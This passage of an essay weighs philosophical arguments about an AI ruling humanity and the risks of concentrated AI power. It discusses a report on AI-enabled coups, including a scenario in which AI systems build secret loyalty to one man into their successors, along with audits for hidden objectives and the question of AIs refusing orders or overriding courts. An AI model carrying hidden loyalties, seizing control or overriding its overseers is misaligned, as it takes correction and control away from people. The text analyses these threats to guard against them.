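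Mill thought his case didn't depend on that difficulty. Even if someone overcame it, one man with superhuman energy would be running everything for what Mill called "a mentally passive people". Few people think hard about a question if their answer will make no difference. If the despot settles all public business, his subjects will turn to private life and amusement. Mill thought their sympathies would shrink too, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it.

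Mill also considered a despot who holds back, like the AI in the example, allowing a free press and elected councils but keeping the final say. Sooner or later, most people will oppose something he wants. If he gives way every time, he has become a constitutional king. If he doesn't, Mill expected a long conflict that the people would win. Until then, they could never forget that they held their liberty "on sufferance". A superintelligence would not have to lose that conflict, so its subjects' liberty might always depend on its permission.

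Mill claimed that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because he weakens the people's will to resist. He thought two generations of mild rule, beginning with the emperor Augustus, had left the Romans too feeble to rebel against Tiberius. His evidence is thin, relying on a few episodes from antiquity and a crude contrast between energetic Europeans and stagnant "Oriental" peoples. Many voters in modern democracies know little about politics yet lead active lives as nurses or engineers.

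A defender of the AI can also argue that if people are better off governing themselves, a ruler with good values will know this and leave them decisions that matter. Mill's argument would then be good advice for a benevolent ruler rather than a reason not to have one. But people may not be able to take responsibility for decisions when they know the AI will step in to prevent a disaster. Learner drivers manage it even though their instructor has a second brake pedal, but they know that one day they will drive alone. Mill similarly accepted temporary dictatorship in an emergency, provided that the dictator used all his power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free.

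Kant objected to benevolent rule in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He called a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it decides how they ought to be happy and they must rely on its kindness. He thought that no general law could rest on happiness, since people have different ideas of it. In his view, the state's job is to secure for each person as much freedom as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else.

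Kant also denied that people could give up such freedom by contract. A contract that left someone with duties and no rights would take away his right to make contracts, and so would cancel itself. He wrote that nobody can become "like a domestic animal", even with a guarantee against being maimed or killed. His argument resembles Sparrow's complaint about pets, and it would apply even if everyone voted to give the AI unlimited power over them.

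But Kant gives Sparrow little support on overthrowing rulers. He held that nobody may coerce the head of state, and that subjects who expect a law to make them unhappy "can do nothing but obey". He also considered a law just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked. Supporters of CEV might like that test. Kant's objection to rulers who treat their subjects as a father treats his children would not apply to a superintelligence that protected everyone's equal freedom and let them pursue happiness in their own way. Its rule would still conflict with his claim that no individual will can make laws for a commonwealth.

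### What makes the AI boss?

People who want the wisest to rule often move from "I know what the law should be" to "I should make the law". The philosopher David Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy, and in *Democratic Authority* (2007) he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

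The missing step would be a principle that whoever knows best may rule by force. In a 2006 debate on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund tested this principle on Catholics. Their right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true, and if they were powerful enough, they could settle the question themselves. That seems wrong even to many people who think Catholicism is true, and Estlund says it seems no better with economists in place of Catholics.

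His own view is that expertise can justify authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable outlooks could accept the claim to expertise. He excludes outlooks that are crazy or vicious, so a Nazi's objection doesn't count. But a reasonable person's objection can count even if she is mistaken. She might suspect, for example, that the experts share a bias nobody has thought to check for.

Estlund was debating the economist Bryan Caplan, who pointed out that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) and said his question was not rhetorical, because some bosses can answer it. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right.

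Estlund argues that fairness alone can't justify democracy, because tossing a coin would be just as fair as holding an election, and much cheaper. Nobody would accept government by coin toss, so our support for elections must also depend on expecting them to produce better decisions than chance. He compares democracy to trial by jury, where a verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, but only because trials tend to reach the truth. If results matter this much, it is harder to dismiss a ruler whose decisions would be far better than those of any electorate.

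Estlund's theory might even favour the AI in this section's example. He guesses that no group's claim to know better would be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, but here everyone already knows that the AI's values are good. He also thinks that a person can come under an authority without agreeing to it, if refusing would have been wrong. For example, if you have helped me a great deal and now need help clearing out your garage, it may be wrong for me to refuse to work under your direction. If so, I have a duty to follow your directions even if I refuse. Someone could similarly argue that it would be wrong to refuse the authority of an AI that would end war.

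This argument may not entitle the AI to use force, since Estlund says that my duty to help in the garage would not entitle you to force me. The argument also depends on everyone knowing that the AI is good, which is far more than any real public is likely to know. If reasonable people still doubted its values, Estlund's question would apply fully, even if their doubts were mistaken.

### When following orders helps

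The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the best case for accepting the AI's authority. He holds that an authority exists to serve the people it directs. *The Service Conception*, an article on his theory, restates two of his conditions for legitimate authority. The first is that a person would act better on the reasons she already has if she followed the authority. The second is that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

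Raz thinks that an authority's order should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts this with a doctor's diagnosis, which is only a reason to believe something. There is a simple argument for letting an order replace one's own judgement, though doing so may seem servile. Suppose a patient choosing alone would pick the right drug 70 times in 100, and an AI would pick it 95 times. If she follows the AI only when she agrees with it, she will take the drug she would have chosen anyway and be right 70 times. To be right 95 times, she has to follow it even when she disagrees.

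Raz's account supports deference most clearly in medicine. If the AI orders people not to take antibiotics for colds, because overuse makes the drugs stop working, it helps them act on a reason they already have. Hardly anyone would rather decide this for themselves and get it wrong than follow an order and get it right. Pettit would call the AI's power domination, but on Raz's account people could still have a duty to obey the order.

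The account does not extend to other medical decisions. A singer with throat cancer might have to choose between an operation that would give her ten more years but destroy her voice, and a treatment that would save her voice but give her only three. The AI can predict how each life would go, and perhaps even which she would be happier with. But many people think a person should make this kind of decision for herself, even at some risk of choosing badly. If they are right, the AI has no authority over it.

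Ethical questions divide in a similar way. Nobody needs to decide for himself whether to take part in a massacre, so an AI that reliably forbade massacres would meet both of Raz's conditions. Whether adults may redesign their own minds is a much harder question. If there is a correct answer and the AI knows it, people would act better by following it, which satisfies the first condition. But some would say that choosing for oneself what to become matters more than choosing correctly. Raz's conditions show where this disagreement lies but don't settle it. If people also disagree about whether the AI understands ethics at all, they can't tell whether it meets even the first condition.

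One vote among millions hardly counts as deciding for oneself, so a supporter of the AI could say that voters would lose very little by giving up their vote. Opponents would reply that citizens can value governing themselves together, much as members of a band value writing their own songs even though none of them controls the result. Raz's supporters and democrats probably disagree mainly about how much weight this value should have against better laws.

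Critics also doubt that being useful gives anyone the right to command. Stephen Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz gives the wrong kind of reasons. I would be foolish to ignore a brilliant investor's advice about my savings, but I wouldn't wrong her by ignoring it, and she couldn't demand that I obey. Others say that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz considers whether consent or community membership might create such a bond, and defends a modified version of his theory.

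Even an AI that is right about what is best for someone needs a separate justification for using force. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* describes a widely held view that nobody may coerce a citizen in the name of an ideal that she could reasonably reject, and treats it as a serious obstacle for any theory that judges authority by its results. An AI might be right that a man should stop drinking, and he might do better by obeying it, but it would not follow that the AI may force him to stop by locking up his alcohol.

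On Raz's account, authority also extends only to particular people and particular matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks that states claim much more authority than this, holding that their laws override every other reason their citizens have unless the laws themselves make an exception. An AI with the final say over everything would make the same claim, and its being better at medicine could not justify it. If a pharmacologist learned to choose her own drugs better than the AI could, she would no longer have any duty to follow its prescriptions, but the AI could still make her take them.

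## Is dividing the power safer than trusting one holder?

If companies build superintelligence, somebody will control it, even if no candidate is trusted. The obvious alternative to one holder is many. Seth Herd argues for a single ruler partly because he claims secure power would improve its holder. He also thinks a flawed ruler may be the lesser evil, because giving such powerful AI to everyone could get everyone killed.

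### If everyone had one

Herd has in mind AI that can invent new weapons or build a better AI. He compares it to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. An ordinary gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but this AI gives its owner the power of the best weapon it can invent. Among millions of owners, a few will be vicious, and whoever strikes first with a new weapon may win outright.

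To survive this, people would need a working defence against every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Defences that work on average would not be enough. Suppose attackers can choose among 20 kinds of weapon, and defences always stop 19 of them but never the twentieth. Attackers choosing at random would fail 95% of the time, but those advised by a clever AI would choose the twentieth and succeed.

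The other way to prevent disaster is to watch everybody closely enough to catch anyone building a weapon before they finish. As computing and manufacturing become more efficient, people will be able to build weapons in smaller spaces, so the surveillance will have to cover more places. Whoever ran such a system could also use it to crush opposition. Herd concludes that the system would create the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to prevent. He allows that encryption might let many parties run the surveillance together without any of them being able to abuse it, though nobody has worked out how.

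Cousin_it, his opponent in the debate, replies that defences improve too. If someone designs a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can design the cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons are harder to hide, so governments with better AI should catch them. He concludes that threatening the whole world gets harder as technology advances. The virus is his least reassuring example, because doctors would have to test, make and deliver the cure while people were dying.

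A commenter objected that cousin_it was betting on every future weapon being easier to stop than to use, although such weapons tend to become easier to build. Cousin_it denied that history shows this trend. He argued that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons, and that powerful countries could always kill on a huge scale, as the Mongols did. He admitted that somebody might invent a doomsday machine that fits in a basement, but he was much more certain that overlords would be dangerous.

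### A rough comparison of the risks

This disagreement depends on how many people or organisations hold such an AI, how likely each is to attempt a catastrophe, and how often defences stop them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 holders and each has a 0.01% chance per year of making an attempt. The chance that at least one of them tries in a given year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the risk of a catastrophe is about 0.1% per year, or about 5% over 50 years.

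Herd puts the risk of a very bad outcome under a single ruler at 1 to 10%. The world would run that risk once, when the ruler took over. On these numbers, dividing power is about as dangerous as trusting a single ruler, but a small change in the defences would make one safer than the other.

| Attempts that defences stop | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 39% |
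| 99% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

If defences stop 90% of attempts, dividing the power carries a far higher risk than Herd's highest estimate for one ruler, but if they stop 99.9%, the risk is below his lowest estimate. The number of holders matters as much. With a million holders, about 100 would make an attempt every year, and defences would have to stop 99.999% of attempts to keep the 50-year risk near 5%.

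Fifty years is an arbitrary cutoff. At a steady 0.1% a year, the total risk reaches 63% after 1,000 years. If defences improve so that the yearly risk halves every decade, the total never rises above about 2%. Cousin_it's argument therefore works only if defences improve faster than weapons do, because merely keeping pace would leave the yearly risk constant.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A virus that killed ten million people would be one, but the survivors could rebuild. If only one successful attack in ten did damage that humanity could never repair, the 50-year risk of irreparable harm would be 0.5% instead of 5%. Herd's estimate leaves out sincere rulers who would lock in their own religion or ideology for everyone. If another one in five rulers would do that, and we count it as a catastrophe, the risk from a single ruler rises to between 21% and 30%.

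Neither figure includes the fight to become the single ruler, in which the rivals might use the very weapons that Herd fears.

### Arrangements in between

Few people want either a single ruler or a superintelligence in every home. Herd would spread AI widely until it became able to threaten humanity's existence. After that, he would prefer a small cooperative group to one person, because averaging several people's wishes would dilute a sadist's. Cousin_it expects such groups to compete, and he thinks the overlords who cared least about ordinary people would tend to win because helping those people uses up resources.

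A society could also let everyone have weaker AI while a few institutions kept the strongest to stop large attacks. People with weaker AI could not defeat a tyrant, but they might make themselves harder to oppress, as some people hope civilian guns do. Herd doubts that this would help much. An AI strong enough to stop every large attack could probably overcome any resistance, and a tyrant who does not need his subjects' loyalty has little to lose by angering them.

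People can also share the use of an AI without sharing control over it. AI companies already work this way. Most people can buy access, but the company decides what the system will refuse to do. One commenter on the debate thought this had worked well so far, but wanted the public to have more say over the restrictions before anyone built a superintelligence. The commenter also wanted to ensure by then that neither the company nor a head of state could seize the system.

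### A coup without soldiers

Preventing anyone from seizing the system is the hard part, and it is the subject of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report with two colleagues, discussed it with the podcast host Daniel Filan in the episode *46*. He described a military coup in Ghana that eventually failed because so many parts of society were unhappy with it. The country could not function without their cooperation, so the new rulers gave way to a more democratic government. Rulers who could replace those people with AI would have had less reason to give way.

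Plotters do not need most of the army. Davidson bases this on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. A coup succeeds when everyone believes it already has, so plotters capture the radio station and announce their victory, and each officer who stays silent helps convince the others. Davidson thinks 10% of a country's military AI systems could be enough if they were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

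Forethought describes three developments that would make a coup more likely. AI systems might openly put a leader's orders first, for example after a president used them to replace officials. They might be secretly loyal to someone, most plausibly the head of the company that built them. And a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI, which could plan the coup, design new weapons or hack into the army's robots.

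In one of the report's scenarios, all three happen together. The US government puts advanced AI development under one man, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into all their successors. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and promises a "more rational governance structure", which he may well believe in.

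Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and said the number was "very made up". Several steps would have to succeed, and he thinks it may be very hard for the plotters to control enough of an automated army's hundreds of different systems without any military contractor noticing. Even so, a plan to divide power should count the chance of a coup among its risks. A coup would give power to someone willing to stage one, who would probably be a worse ruler than the average candidate.

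### The countermeasures

Most of Forethought's countermeasures are meant to stop anyone from becoming irremovable. They respond to the objection's fourth premise, that nobody can make an irremovable ruler correct an error.

One safeguard is to write rules against coups into government contracts and into the documents that describe how AI systems should behave. The systems would obey the law and refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI. This would restore a check that soldiers and officials have provided in the past by refusing orders. But it could fail because many steps towards a coup look innocent. A search for weaknesses in a computer network is the same whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. Plotters could also lie to an AI about what was happening. And in a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts might disagree about what the law was.

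Audits for secret loyalties address the second premise, that self-assessment is unreliable, by giving the public better evidence than a company's assurances. In an experiment that Forethought cites, teams that could see a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. An audit's value therefore depends on how much access the company allows. Auditors would also struggle if their own AI was much weaker than the one they were examining. Davidson suggests that companies store copies of their models somewhere safe, so that auditors can test them again years later with better tools. That might deter a plotter who expected the coup to take a long time.

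Forethought also wants companies to secure their AI against their own executives. Different teams would control different stages of training, and more than one person would review all the code. A digital fingerprint of the finished model would reveal later tampering. These precautions also answer the second premise, since nobody would have to rely on the chief executive's own judgment of his integrity. Two employees who conspired could still get around them. The precautions would also slow the work, which gives even an honest company a reason to drop them in a race.

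If governments buy military AI from several companies, one company's system can check another's. Davidson imagines a robot that one system controls and a second can shut down. This would help preserve the ability to remove a ruler, but it would also block more lawful orders. If each system had an independent 10% chance of going along with an illegal order, both would do so only 1% of the time. But if each also had an independent 10% chance of blocking a lawful order, the robots would fail to carry out 19% of lawful orders, and generals at war would want to remove the second system. The second system would add little protection if both companies had used the same AI to build their systems.

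If auditors, legislators and rival parties also had the most capable AI, they could stop a would-be ruler. But sharing it revives Herd's worry, because every new holder could misuse it. Forethought would therefore share more dangerous capabilities less widely. Nearly everyone could have AI that gives strategic advice, while hacking tools would go first to people who protect important systems. AI for developing weapons would stay under the oversight of several government bodies.

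Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. It gave companies such as Apple and Google access so they could defend their systems with it. This was probably sensible, but it left a private company to decide whom to protect first.

Forethought would also avoid merging all advanced AI development into one national project unless other dangers required it, because no outsiders could then audit the project. However, a single project could reduce the pressure to race and might be better at keeping out foreign spies. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed single project would be safer than the present situation, in which little restrains the companies, but that several well-regulated projects would be safer still. Having several projects doesn't address the third premise, that sincere rulers can want incompatible worlds,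 and may make their conflict worse by giving each of them an AI to fight with.

Forethought argues that everyone has an interest in making sure nobody can seize power, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to do it. The two company heads could agree on that today despite their incompatible ideals, without first settling whether people may redesign their minds. But the argument weakens as AI improves, because the leaders of the top companies and governments will realise that they could seize power themselves.

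A determined leader could also remove many of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but hopes that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would seize power only if it were easy.

### Who should check the powerful?

Politicians and company heads argued publicly about outside checks in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. They could watch a model being developed instead of examining only the finished product, which would make a secret loyalty harder to hide. Their influence would still depend on what the company let them see and whether anyone could make it act on their findings.

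President Trump saw no need for such checks and said, according to an Axios report that month, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. His view answers Plato's question of who should rule, while Amodei's proposal comes closer to answering Popper's question of how to limit the damage a bad ruler can do. One advantage of Trump's view is that voters can replace a president, whereas nobody elects an evaluator. But a head of state is also among the people best placed to carry out the kind of coup that Forethought describes, and being strong and smart would make him better at it.

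On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page White House Accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also bring in an independent outside auditor, and a committee of its board should make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It puts no government agency in charge of compliance, and it does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

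Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump called this approach "self-policing". In October he also announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI.

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They made these commitments at a meeting on 3 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January.

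An outside auditor is an improvement on a company's own word, but the accord mostly guards against a different danger from the one in the benevolent-dictator objection. According to Mondaq, the risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that unexpectedly break into computer systems. Checks for these risks would not catch an executive who used a perfectly obedient model to take power. Even an auditor who discovered the executive's plans might not stop him if the auditor reported only to a board he controlled.

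### An AI that can refuse

Developers could also build the check into the AI itself, because a value-aligned AI could refuse an improper order even if every auditor and judge had failed to stop it. If AI systems replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd, there is a strong case for making those systems able to refuse too.

Cousin_it adds that obedient AI may not be much easier to build. Its developers would have to teach it what counts as manipulating or misleading the person it obeys, so that it doesn't gradually change him, and that already means teaching it a good deal of morality.

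Defenders of obedience reply that developers may teach the AI the wrong values. A company might train an assistant never to write erotica, and a superintelligence with the same training might conclude that human sexuality is immoral and remove it from everyone by force. If the AI accepted correction, its makers could fix the mistake. A rule against interfering when people retrain the AI is also easier to specify than everything that is good, because the AI can follow the rule by doing nothing.

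A system could combine the two by refusing to take part in serious wrongs without resisting correction, which is roughly what Anthropic asks of Claude. The power to refuse an order is much smaller than the power to give one. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd does not gain control of the country, and if his judgement is bad, his commander can usually find another soldier.

The comparison with human soldiers fails if one AI model does the work of the whole army. Soldiers differ, so some will refuse an order that others obey, but identical copies of a model given the same order would probably all refuse or all obey. A refusal would then work as a veto over the government. If the model had mistaken values, it could leave an elected government unable to stop a violent rebellion, and voters could do nothing about it until somebody retrained or replaced the model.

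Tying the AI to the law seems to avoid this, because the AI would no longer have to rely on its own idea of what is good. But in his interview with Davidson, Filan pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, and that an automated army loyal to British law would have fought to keep them. Davidson agreed that a simple rule of following the law might lock in too much, and considered the case of California trying to secede with the support of most Americans but no legal right. The way the army is automated will determine which side it takes, even if the people who automate it never consider the question.

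Davidson suggested that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were reasonable and acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is there because the judges might be part of a coup. But the AI may then have to decide whether the real judges are acting in good faith, and disregard their ruling if it thinks they are not. The AI would therefore have the final say in the crisis where people most needed a check on their leaders.
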